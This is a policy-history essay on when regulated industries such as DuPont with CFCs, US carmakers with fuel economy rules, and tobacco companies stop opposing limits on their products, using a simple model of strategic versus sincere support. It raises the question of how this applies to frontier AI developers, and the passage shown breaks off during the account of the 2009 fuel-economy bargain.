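# When regulated industries stop opposing restraint, and what this suggests about frontier AI developers

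## How to tell that an industry has stopped opposing a limit, and why it might

Companies usually fight rules that limit what they may make or sell. Sometimes they stop, and a few have asked for the limit they had opposed. DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans), endorsed an international limit on them in 1986. Cigarette companies agreed to strict federal regulation in 1997, and carmakers in the United States accepted much tougher fuel economy standards in 2009. Accounts of these reversals often cite five conditions: a profitable substitute, the threat of stricter or conflicting rules, legal liability, an advantage over rivals, and damage to reputation. It is an open question whether any of the five applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic,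 Google, Meta and xAI.

| Case | Harm or first rule comes to public notice | Position changes | Limit accepted | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974, hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer | 1986 | International limit on emissions | 12 |
| Fuel economy | 1975, first US fuel economy law | 2009 | Fleet average of 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016 | 34 |
| Tobacco | 1964, US Surgeon General's report on smoking | 1997 | Federal regulation of cigarettes, in return for immunity from class actions | 33 |

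The gaps are less certain than they look, because each case has more than one plausible turning point. In September 1986 DuPont backed a United Nations protocol to limit CFC emissions worldwide, while maintaining that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. Smith (1998) also dates the end of the company's years of opposition to 1986. But DuPont did not adopt the goal of a total phase-out until March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Carmakers also moved in two steps. They accepted 35.5 miles per gallon in 2009, according to the White House's *President Obama Announces National Fuel Efficiency Policy*. In 2011 thirteen companies accepted 54.5 by model year 2025, according to the White House's *President Obama Announces Historic 54.5 mpg Fuel Efficiency Standard*.

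It is hardest to say when the tobacco industry changed its position. A June 1997 deal would have brought what the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress* calls strict federal regulation, but it needed an act of Congress to take effect. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* notes that the industry had already said it was willing to end all radio and television advertising by September 1970. Counting that as the change of position shortens the wait from 33 years to about six.

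### Restraint and disclosure

Restraint here means a rule or binding commitment that limits how much, how fast or in what form a company may make or sell a product. A duty only to report or disclose doesn't count, since a company can meet it and go on selling as much of the same product as before. The advertising ban is a borderline case because it restricts how a company promotes cigarettes but not the cigarettes themselves. The 1997 text goes much further. Its preamble, in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997* (1997), promises a "total reformation and restructuring" of how companies make, market and distribute tobacco.

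Disclosure requirements can even protect an industry from restraint. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required a health warning on every pack. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the act also prohibited any other health warning and let cigarette advertisements go without one for three years. Friedman, writing for History.com, describes a four-year bar on new labelling or advertising requirements from federal, state and local bodies, and quotes the historian Allan Brandt, who regards this kind of pre-emption as the industry's overall strategy. Pre-emption ordinarily means that a national law overrides state or local rules on the same matter, but the 1965 act restricted federal agencies too. A company that endorses a label or a reporting duty may therefore still oppose every limit on its product.

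### Interest, preference and position

A company may endorse a real limit without wanting it. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023), a study of three decades of American climate politics, distinguishes a company's interest, preference and position, which ordinary talk of corporate "support" treats as one thing. A company's interest is what makes it money, given its assets, products and rivals. Its preference is how it ranks possible policies by their effect on that interest. Its position is the support or opposition it expresses in a particular political situation. For instance, a utility that burns mostly coal profits from emitting carbon for free, so it prefers no carbon limit to a lax one, and a lax one to a strict one. If its managers expect some limit, they may well publicly support the lax one.

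That utility's support would be strategic, meaning that the company would rather not have the rule but backs it because it expects something worse otherwise. Support is sincere when the rule serves the company's own economic interest. In Vormedal and Meckling's account, sincere support tends to be more forceful and last longer, whereas strategic support can turn back into opposition as soon as the political climate changes. They arrange the possibilities in a two-by-two table, shown here with simplified labels.

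| | Political climate against reform | Political climate for reform |
|---|---|---|
| **Company's interest against reform** | Opposition | Strategic support |
| **Company's interest for reform** | Non-participation | Sincere support |

A company's silence about a rule is poor evidence that it opposes it. Even a company that would gain from the rule may stay silent if the rule is unlikely to pass, because speaking up would use up political goodwill and achieve nothing.

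A company's position on a limit and its underlying interest change for different reasons. Threats of regulation, activist campaigns and the example of other companies change the political climate, which on this theory produces only strategic support. In one of the study's examples, European food retailers began to support restrictions on imports of genetically modified food in the mid-1990s because they feared for their brands. New technology and the effects of earlier laws can change the interest itself. Large textile producers in England came to favour the Factory Act of 1833, which banned child labour and limited working hours, once they had steam-powered equipment and their smaller, water-driven competitors still relied on children. Economists call it raising rivals' costs when a company gains from a rule because the rule burdens its competitors more than itself.

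### Testing whether support is sincere

Outsiders can see a company's position but not the reason for it, which Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, call the problem of preferences. The same endorsement can express a genuine preference or "reluctant acquiescence" by a company in a weak political position. Vormedal and Meckling use two tests to tell these apart. The first is whether the position matches the company's assets, such as the share of coal in a utility's generation or the fuel economy of a carmaker's fleet. The second is whether the position stays the same across forums and political climates, which a company fails if it praises a bill in public while paying a trade association to defeat it.

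The history of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, shows why an industry's statements need to be compared across time and audiences. Shortly before Congress passed it in 1965, a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers said that industry could strongly support a major part of the bill. Read alone, that looks like an endorsement. Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, compared such statements with recordings of President Johnson's telephone calls, minutes of closed committee sessions and the papers of business groups, and concluded that the main business groups and their allies never favoured the programme. It had only become more likely to pass. By 1960 its opponents could see that some version would eventually become law, so the American Medical Association and business groups helped to promote a modest state-based scheme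 for the poor, hoping to head off the larger one. After the Democratic landslide of 1964, the Association spent nearly $1 million advertising another limited alternative. The White House invited no representative of business to the signing ceremony.

Peter Swenson reads the same years differently, arguing that much business support for American welfare programmes was real and citing private communications that express it. Chapin (2019) agrees with him on Medicare, and adds that trade associations often took conservative stands without strong backing from their members. Broockman himself allows that a group may instead exaggerate its opposition to win further concessions. The disagreement is partly about who speaks for "business". A trade association's statement is weak evidence either way about a particular member's position, and the member's own assets and lobbying are better evidence.

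The asset test has its own weakness, because the analyst has to infer a company's interests. Vormedal and Meckling acknowledge that leadership, ownership and culture affect how a company sees its interests, and that companies weigh future profits against present ones differently. A carmaker that sells mainly petrol cars but plans to sell mainly electric ones could pass or fail, depending on the year the analyst chooses.

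### A rule for when a company gives in

Broockman puts the logic of strategic support in words: a company backs a policy it does not truly want if that policy is more feasible than its real preference and better for it than the likely outcome if it does nothing. The rule below turns this into arithmetic. It is a deliberate simplification and comes from none of the works cited. A company stops fighting when

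*offered ≥ (1 − p) × none + p × stricter − fighting*

Here "offered" is the company's profit under the proposed rule, "none" is its profit with no rule, and "stricter" is its profit under a harsher rule. "Fighting" is the cost of continued opposition, and p is the chance that the harsher rule takes effect if the company keeps opposing the proposed one.

Suppose a company would earn 100 with no rule, 70 under the offered rule and 40 under a stricter one, and that fighting the offered rule costs 5. If p is the chance that fighting leads to the stricter rule rather than no rule, fighting is worth 95 − 60p on average. The company gives in when p reaches 25/60, or about 42%, because fighting is then worth no more than the 70 it would earn under the offered rule. At p = 50%, fighting is worth 65, so the company accepts the rule. If an election then cuts p to 30%, fighting is worth 77 and the company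 has reason to resume its opposition. Its support was strategic, meaning that it depended on the threat of the stricter rule. Support is sincere when the company would earn at least as much under the offered rule as with no rule, because it would then support the rule even at p = 0.

A trigger is a change in a company's circumstances that makes opposing a limit worth less to the company than accepting it. Each of the five conditions can act as a trigger by changing a figure in the rule. A substitute and an advantage over rivals share a row in the table below because both raise the company's profit under the offered rule.

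| What changes | Figure that moves | Chance of the stricter rule at which the company gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 42% |
| Substitute, or advantage over rivals | Offered rule, 70 to 85 | 17% |
| Liability | No rule, 100 to 80 | 12.5% |
| Regulatory threat: harsher rule in prospect | Stricter rule, 40 to 20 | 31% |
| Reputational damage | Cost of fighting, 5 to 15 | 25% |

The sizes of these changes are arbitrary, so the table does not rank the triggers. A regulatory threat, meaning a credible prospect that government will impose a stricter rule if the company does not accept a milder one, can also work by raising p, the actual chance, towards the threshold, which stays at 42%. A patchwork, in which a company must meet differing rules in different states or countries, lowers the 40, because complying with several sets of rules costs more than complying with one. An offer that pre-empts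 the patchwork raises the 70. Pass-through, the part of a new cost that a company recovers by charging its customers more, also raises the 70.

In the table's example, a substitute that raises the 70 to 85 makes the company easier to persuade, but the company would still prefer no rule. Vormedal and Meckling treat market change as a source of sincere support. By this arithmetic, that holds only when the change raises the figure for the offered rule to 100 or more.

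If lawsuits cost the company 20 whatever rule is in force, all three profits fall by 20 and the threshold stays at 42%. Lawsuits push a company towards a deal when the deal offers relief from them, which is why immunity was so central to the 1997 tobacco proposal. American employers had made a similar calculation much earlier. Most disliked the expense and unpredictability of suits over workplace injuries, and Hacker and Pierson cite a 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers in which 95% of employers favoured automatic compensation instead. Compensation laws were not restraint, because they put a price on accidents without limiting any product, but they too replaced an unknown cost with a known one.

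The rule also depends on settlements lasting. The opponents of Medicare got their modest scheme in 1960, but it did not stop the larger one. In 1965 Wilbur Mills, the chairman of the House committee in charge, combined the administration's plan with both of its rivals, including the one the American Medical Association had advertised, into a single bill, so the concessions made the final programme bigger.

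### What the rule leaves out

The formula leaves out conviction, though executives may come to believe that their product does harm and act on that belief at some cost. DuPont credited new scientific findings for its 1988 decision, whereas *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the company's support for international regulation to its economic interests, the threat of domestic rules and the political effect of the ozone hole's discovery. The influence of scientific evidence is hard to isolate because it affects several terms in the formula at once. A finding of harm can persuade a chief executive, but it also makes a stricter rule more likely, strengthens lawsuits and makes fighting regulation more damaging to the company's reputation.

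A company's choice also depends on its rivals. A company that accepts a limit its rivals escape may lose sales, while one that holds out after the rest have settled bears the cost of opposition alone. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont waited for the industry's trade alliance to announce its position before revealing its own. *From Foe to Friend?* (Vormedal 2011) describes tipping points at which a critical mass of leading industries begins to push for regulation. In the formula, p and the profit under the offered rule both depend on what competitors do, so a small change in one company's circumstances can shift the whole industry's position or leave every company's position unchanged.

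The largest caution about this evidence is that CFCs, fuel economy and tobacco are famous because the industry changed its position. These three cases cannot show how many other industries faced the same lawsuits or threats and kept fighting, so they cannot show how often a trigger works. The waiting times in the opening table also leave out any industry that still resists, even after fifty years, so the typical wait is probably longer than 12 to 34 years. Vormedal and Meckling's study partly corrects for this because it follows utilities, oil companies and carmakers that kept up their opposition as well as those that shifted.

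A company that defends a rule years after its adoption may not have wanted it at the time. According to Hacker and Pierson, the company may have given up hope of repeal, officials may have softened the rule in practice, or the firms that the rule hurt most may have gone out of business, leaving its beneficiaries to speak for the industry. Statements made before a rule passed, when companies could still oppose it, are therefore better evidence of what they wanted than later praise.

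## A profitable substitute: DuPont and CFCs

DuPont argued publicly about CFCs for twelve years before it accepted any international limit on them, leaving a long record of what it wanted during that time. CFCs, which DuPont sold as Freon, were one of its great successes. They were nontoxic, nonflammable and cheap to make, and from the 1930s they displaced more dangerous refrigerants such as ammonia. Manufacturers later also used them as propellants in spray cans, solvents for cleaning electronics and gases for blowing insulating foam.

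### The ozone theory and the loss of the aerosol market

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, break down there and release chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which would cause more skin cancer.

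DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it did not specify what evidence would count as credible or who would judge it. Maxwell and Briscoe recount that the company urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results of a research programme to which the industry contributed $3–5 million, and warned that CFC-related businesses employed more than 200,000 Americans.

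Companies that filled spray cans began to give up CFCs before the federal government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Others followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, New York required labels on them, and in 1978 the federal government banned non-essential aerosol uses. The consumer-goods companies gave up little, because replacing CFCs in aerosols was technically easy, as Falkner notes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Johnson Wax was also among the companies that broke with the rest of the industry in Europe in the late 1980s. European aerosol makers had hoped that the chemical industry would supply a near-identical propellant, but once some firms began to advertise "ozone friendly" products, the rest switched to hydrocarbons, which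 were cheaper than the chemical industry's replacement.

The American ban did DuPont lasting harm. Maxwell and Briscoe report that US producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market. Factories stood partly idle, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments had rejected the American approach.

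In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the controls to other uses and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped organise a trade association of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The pressure soon eased with little effort from the Alliance. The National Academy of Sciences, which had predicted ozone depletion of 16%, lowered its estimate to 2–4% in 1982 and 1983, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its chemists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Published figures for its spending on this research range from $3–4 million a year to Falkner's total of about $70 million for the second half of the 1970s.

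### The ozone hole and two changes of position

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Researchers disagreed about whether chlorine from industry had caused it, but the politics changed at once. By 1986 EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reviewed the evidence. CFC production was growing again, because refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. In almost every scenario they ran, continued growth caused significant ozone loss. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

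DuPont's public statement of September 1986 shows little change in its view of the science. The company still called the uncertainties large and still cited measurements showing no persistent change in global ozone over twenty years. In the late 1970s it had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait for more research. Now it argued that research might take decades and that nobody could name a safe rate of growth, so governments should limit emissions in the meantime. The statement also argued that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to produce the substitutes, and that with the right incentives DuPont could introduce them in volume in roughly five years.

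The five-year estimate strengthened the case for going further. EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out within a decade, whereas DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut by the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty because it was milder than the domestic regulation the company otherwise expected. Its support was conditional on American negotiators being able to assure it that the terms would give European producers no advantage.

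In early 1988 three senators wrote to remind DuPont of its 1974 pledge. At the start of March the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, said that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international team of scientists with McFarland as its only industry member, reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere. Earlier models had predicted losses only in the long term. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would aim for a total phase-out of CFCs. It gave no date, though according to the Los Angeles Times officials hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. A lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, called it a late conversion but better than none.

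### Why a limit could pay

INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school teaching case, has students consider why DuPont did not do in the early 1970s what it did in 1988. Much of the reason was the economics of CFCs and their replacements.

DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, but it made little profit from CFCs. They had become a commodity, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. Its CFC sales of about $600 million a year made up only 2% of its total revenue in 1987, according to Falkner, and an even smaller share of its profit, because margins on CFCs were below the company's average. After-tax operating income on CFCs was 1.6% of sales in the late 1970s and about 3% in the early 1980s. At 3%, income on $600 million of sales would be $18 million a year. DuPont wrote in 1992 that ceasing to make CFCs "would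 have no meaningful impact" on its financial results.

Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two main CFCs. At those prices, a producer could lose 80–90% of its tonnage and still bring in the same revenue. The substitutes also cost more to make, so revenue overstates the gain, but margins would probably still rise. Each substitute needed difficult process engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in capital, which few companies could supply.

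Customers could afford the higher price because CFCs were a small percentage of the cost of a new refrigerator or air conditioner. If the share was 1%, to use an illustrative figure, a fivefold price would raise the cost of the appliance by 4% and a tenfold price by 9%. Appliance makers could easily pass on the increase if they all faced it, but none would volunteer to pay it while competitors could still buy cheap CFCs. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" on price. A limit on CFCs would create the market by removing the cheaper option. The limit had to be worldwide, because producers in unregulated countries would otherwise go on supplying the old chemicals.

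This also explains why the aerosol ban of the 1970s gave DuPont no such opportunity. The ban applied only in the United States, and it covered the one large use where customers could switch to other propellants without DuPont's help.

### Science, fear of domestic rules, profit and patents

DuPont has always said that it followed the science. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (1988), Glas, who then ran the Freon division, wrote that the company's position had evolved with the best available scientific information. Another executive, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the phase-out during the week it was decided. The speed of the decision supports their account, since managers accepted the phase-out less than a week after the Ozone Trends Panel's report.

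Falkner is not persuaded, arguing that the report neither proved that CFCs had caused the losses nor prescribed any policy, and that DuPont could have kept defending the 50% cut as a reasonable precaution, as most CFC users did. Maxwell and Briscoe consider the evidence stronger, because aircraft measurements in 1987 had already linked chlorine to the Antarctic hole. Even on their reading, science better explains the move from a 50% cut to a phase-out in 1988 than the original shift in 1986, when DuPont described the science as unsettled. European producers had access to the same research in 1986 but accepted a limit only if it allowed some growth.

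Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed in 1986 that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. ICI and Atochem faced no comparable threat at home. Maxwell and Briscoe judge that the European companies had the same long-term economic interest as DuPont, so the threat is a good explanation of why DuPont moved first. The substitutes were as much a result of this threat as a separate cause of DuPont's change of mind. DuPont began researching them in the mid-1970s, when a ban looked possible, and stopped in the early 1980s, when it did not. It resumed the research in 1986 and spent over $30 million on it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

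The threat of regulation alone doesn't explain why, in March 1988, DuPont announced a goal of phasing out CFCs. No government required this, though Congress was considering bills that went beyond the treaty. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, a vice-president argued internally that other producers would publicly quit CFCs if DuPont did not, and that DuPont should take the largest share of the credit. They add that the company had already moved decidedly towards substitutes in 1986, so the announcement sped up an existing plan. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, quotes the head of the Freon division as seeing "tremendous market potential" once regulation removed 70% of a $3 billion market.

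Nobody could be sure of the profit, which weakens the profit explanation. When DuPont announced the phase-out, its main candidate for refrigeration, HFC-134a, still needed at least five years of safety tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* described the decision as a high-risk race and reported that DuPont had recently found that a promising solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals. Falkner calls the treaty a second-best solution for the producers, who had fought regulation for over ten years, and doubts that a win-win outcome was ever available to them. Maxwell and Briscoe think the treaty could turn a marginal business into a lucrative one. The disagreement is about whether DuPont would have chosen the treaty over no rule, which is the test of sincere support. It probably would not have in 1986, when its research had barely restarted.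 It had much more reason to once it had put hundreds of millions of dollars into substitutes that would sell only if CFCs were limited.

Expiring patents are the weakest explanation for DuPont's change of position. Mostafa Tolba, then head of the United Nations Environment Programme, said in 1990 that the industry had backed the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision. The timing supports their account, since the patents had expired in the 1940s, some forty years before the company changed its position. Their expiry does help explain why CFCs had become a low-margin commodity. Control over new technology also mattered. At the 1990 talks in London, governments rejected mandatory licensing of the substitutes to developing countries, which protected the large producers' position.

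A combination of two motives best fits the evidence. The threat of American rules explains when DuPont moved, and why it moved before its European rivals. The prospect of selling something more profitable explains why it chose to shape a limit instead of fighting to the end, and why it did not later return to opposition. Scientific findings strengthened both motives.

### What DuPont went on resisting

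DuPont supported a particular limit on a particular timetable. In January 1990, it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation and cites a congressional report for this one. A year later, DuPont executives were encouraging the head of EPA to speed up the timetable, and President George H. W. Bush then set the end of 1995 as the American deadline. New findings about Arctic ozone had appeared since the testimony. DuPont had also planned to begin commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990.

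DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but this proved too soon for its customers. American carmakers pointed to 140 million cars whose air conditioners would need refills, and Falkner recounts that the government asked DuPont to keep producing CFCs for another year.

DuPont fought hardest over the first generation of substitutes, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are closely related to CFCs and also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. The company planned to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with them. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont told Congress in 1990 that no other technology could serve every current use in the near term, and that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. It had made a similar argument for CFCs in the 1970s. Congress nonetheless included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used HCFC,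 in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. In 1991 DuPont conceded that the most damaging HCFCs needed regulation, but it kept defending the milder ones. In 1992 the American delegation won permission for HCFCs in the air conditioners of large buildings until 2030, an outcome Falkner credits largely to lobbying by chemical and refrigeration companies.

Congress also reduced what producers could earn from the phase-out. A limit on supply raises the price of what remains, so a producer can profit from scarcity without developing anything new. DuPont held its CFC prices down at first, hoping to keep customers for its substitutes. Congress, urged on by environmental groups, taxed the chemicals in the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989, and the tax took effect at the start of 1990. Maxwell and Briscoe mistakenly place it in the 1990 amendments.

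The market for substitutes also did not develop as DuPont had planned. Electronics manufacturers had long insisted that the solvent CFC-113 was essential, and chemical companies had warned that it would be the hardest to replace. Then AT&T and others found that they could clean circuit boards with a naturally derived product, or redesign the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. The producers kept most of the refrigeration market, where they had close ties to equipment makers, but not all of it. Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer, had been the first chemical company to stop making CFCs and had expanded production of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the next generation of substitutes. German refrigerator makers instead adopted a hydrocarbon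 design that Greenpeace had promoted. A company that supports a limit in order to sell the replacement can therefore lose customers to other alternatives.

### Limits on the substitutes' substitutes

HFCs contain no chlorine, so they do not deplete ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, told a House of Representatives committee that DuPont now wanted a faster phase-out of HCFCs in rich and poor countries alike, because alternatives existed for virtually every use. The company also favoured a cap on the HFCs with the strongest warming effect. Fifteen months earlier, DuPont had announced refrigerants for car air conditioners with about 3% of the warming effect of HFC-134a, which the European Union had already decided to phase out of new car models from 2011. McFarland also cited the CFC tax as a measure that encouraged good market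 behaviour.

| Chemical and date | DuPont's position on a limit | State of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs, early 1980s | Opposed | Too toxic or too costly, research halted |
| CFCs, 1986 | Asked for a worldwide limit | Candidates known, about five years from market |
| CFCs, 1988 | Aimed for total phase-out | HFC-134a in safety tests |
| HCFCs, 1990 | Opposed an early ban | HFCs not yet in large-scale use |
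| HCFCs, 2007 | Backed a faster phase-out | In production for virtually every use |
| HFCs, 2007 | Backed a cap | Low-warming refrigerant announced in 2006 |

Over these twenty-five years, DuPont accepted limits on each chemical when it expected to have a replacement and resisted them when it did not. Political pressure also varied during this period, so the table cannot show how much each factor influenced DuPont's position.

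The recent history of HFC rules is a better test, because the government relaxed them. In 2016, countries meeting in Kigali added a phase-down of HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act in 2020 with bipartisan support, which Chemnick (2026), in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*, attributes to the spread of alternative-coolant factories across many states. The act cuts the total supply of HFCs and lets EPA restrict their use in particular kinds of equipment. EPA issued those restrictions in 2023. Chemours, which took over DuPont's fluorochemicals business in 2015, and several trade associations asked EPA to change specific provisions, according to EPA's *Petitions for Reconsideration of the Technology Transitions 2023 Final Rule*.

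In May 2026 EPA loosened the restrictions. Under the 2023 rule, new supermarket systems could use only refrigerants with a warming effect of up to 150 or 300 times that of carbon dioxide, depending on the equipment. According to EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), the new rule raises that limit to 1,400 times until 2032 and gives cold-storage warehouses until then to meet their own limit. EPA expects savings of $976 million by 2050. Chemnick reports that the estimate fully counted only the upfront savings from buying cheaper equipment and left out the effect on manufacturers that had invested in alternatives.

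Many of the producers objected to the relaxation, some while the rule was still a draft, which suggests that they had not supported the limits only for fear of something worse. Solstice Advanced Materials, which Honeywell spun off in 2025 and which makes alternatives to HFCs, asked EPA to preserve the 2023 requirements as far as possible and suggested shorter extensions for food retailers. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigeration that runs on carbon dioxide, had tripled its workforce at a factory in Georgia to meet the original dates. Lennox, a maker of cooling equipment, told EPA in October 2025 that a delay would cancel existing orders and leave it with excess materials. The 1980 CFC alliance is now called the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, and its director, John Hurst, complained that the delay would reward the companies that had not invested. The global treaty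 had given China more time, and manufacturers there could now sell older and cheaper equipment to American grocers.

Chemours was calmer. Its spokesperson told Chemnick that the transition was already well advanced, particularly in homes and small businesses, and that the change would not alter underlying demand. That view is plausible for a company whose largest customers have already switched, and it shows that a producer can favour a limit without needing it to stay strict. The companies with most to lose from the relaxation were those whose factories and stock depended on the 2026 and 2027 deadlines.

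Distributors and contractors challenged the new rule in court in June 2026. According to PHCC (2026), one of the trade associations that brought the case, they argue that the rule increases demand for HFCs in supermarkets and cold storage while the law is shrinking the supply. NRDC, an environmental group, challenged the same rule in July (*Petition for Review*, 2026). One of the distributors' associations in the June case had also asked EPA to reconsider parts of the stricter 2023 version.

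## The threat of stricter and conflicting rules: carmakers and fuel economy

Carmakers accepted much tougher fuel economy standards in 2009 even though they had no equivalent of DuPont's new refrigerants to sell. They still depended on petrol vehicles, which they would have to redesign at some expense. But the rules they expected to face if they refused had changed. Three later administrations have rewritten the same standards, so there is also a long record of how the companies responded as the threat weakened, returned and weakened again.

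### How the standards work

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) programme in 1975, during an oil shock, to reduce American dependence on the Middle East, as NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) recounts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets the standards. Each one applies to the average of all the new vehicles a company sells in a model year, so a company may sell thirsty pickups as long as it sells enough efficient cars. Regulators weight the average by sales and calculate it from the fuel each model uses:

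*fleet average = vehicles sold ÷ the sum, over all models, of (sales ÷ miles per gallon)*

A company that sells 100,000 cars rated at 40 miles per gallon (mpg) and 100,000 trucks rated at 20 mpg has an average of 26.7 mpg rather than 30, because the trucks burn twice as much fuel over the same distance. For decades a company that missed its standard had to pay a fine, unless it had enough credits from years when it had exceeded it.

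In 2010 EPA added a second set of rules, which limited greenhouse gases in grams per mile. The two sets overlap heavily, because burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8,890 grams of carbon dioxide. A limit of 250 grams per mile is therefore equivalent to about 35.5 mpg, the figure in the 2009 deal.

The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own vehicle emission limits, but Congress made an exception for California, which had such limits before the federal government did. EPA must waive the bar when California asks, unless it makes one of three findings listed in Harvard EELP's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards & Greenhouse Gas Standards*. These are that the state was arbitrary in judging its standards at least as protective as the federal ones, that California does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", and that they are inconsistent with the act's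 federal provisions. According to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* (2026), EPA has granted more than 50 of these waivers since the 1960s. Other states may not write their own limits, but they may copy California's exactly. By 2020 fourteen states and the District of Columbia had done so, and they made up nearly 40% of the market for new vehicles.

The patchwork that carmakers complained about was therefore only two sets of rules, the federal one and California's. It could still be expensive if a company had to meet the average separately in each state. Suppose the company above sells half its vehicles in a state where three-quarters of buyers choose cars, and half in a state where three-quarters choose trucks. Its average is 32 mpg in the first state and 22.9 mpg in the second. It would meet a 26 mpg standard nationally but miss it in the second state, where it would have to discount its cars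 or ration its trucks.

The reach of California's power was also in dispute. The 1975 law bars states from regulating fuel economy and has no exception for California. Because limiting carbon dioxide in effect limits fuel use, opponents could argue that California's greenhouse gas rules were fuel economy rules, as the first Trump administration later did.

### How the pressure built

In 2002 California passed a law limiting greenhouse gases from cars. Carmakers challenged it in court, and the administration of George W. Bush refused the waiver that the state needed to enforce it. These obstacles held up California's law, but the industry suffered two federal defeats in 2007. In April the Supreme Court ruled that EPA had authority to regulate greenhouse gases. Later that year Congress required a fleet average of at least 35 mpg by 2020. The industry's trade association, the Alliance of Automobile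 Manufacturers, had opposed that target. When that failed, it and the three Detroit companies lobbied, also unsuccessfully, for a slower timetable and a lower target of 30 mpg for light trucks.

Late in 2008 General Motors (GM) and Chrysler were close to bankruptcy, and President Bush lent them $13.4 billion. Barack Obama had said before his election that he supported California's request for a waiver. On 26 January 2009, six days after taking office, he signed memoranda on fuel economy and on the waiver. Thirteen other states were ready to follow California.

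By then either EPA or California could impose a stricter rule, whatever the industry achieved in Congress. A company facing several routes to a stricter rule has to block all of them. Suppose EPA and California each had an independent 40% chance of imposing one. The chance that at least one would do so is then 64%. In the worked example of when a company gives in, the threshold was 42%, so the company would settle if it faced both routes but not if it faced only one.

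### The bargain of May 2009

Administration officials called the carmakers in one at a time during April. Tankersley (2009) reports in *Ford's last-minute cold feet put emissions deal at risk* that officials told the companies the limits were not negotiable, but that they could say what they needed to meet them. Most signed on after winning more flexible terms. On the Sunday before the announcement, a senior Ford executive telephoned the White House to say the company had redone its calculations and might not survive the deal. More calculations and more pressure from the White House kept Ford in.

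| Party | What it gave | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers | Accepted limits equivalent to 35.5 mpg by 2016, and an end to their lawsuits | One national rule for 2012–2016, with a slower start than California's |
| California | Counted compliance with the federal rule as compliance with its own for 2012–2016 | Its waiver, a national limit that reached its 2016 goal, and freedom to set its own limits later |
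| Federal government | Coordinated rules from EPA and NHTSA | An industry that promised not to challenge them |

According to EPA's *2009 Commitment Letters for MY 2012-2016 Light-Duty National Program*, nine carmakers and two trade associations wrote letters showing support. The companies' promises were narrower than that. General Motors (2009) promised not to contest a waiver for model years 2009 to 2016 if California revised its regulations as agreed, and not to contest the federal rules if the agencies adopted them substantially as proposed. Ford (2009) and the foreign carmakers' association, AIAM (2009), made both promises in nearly identical words.

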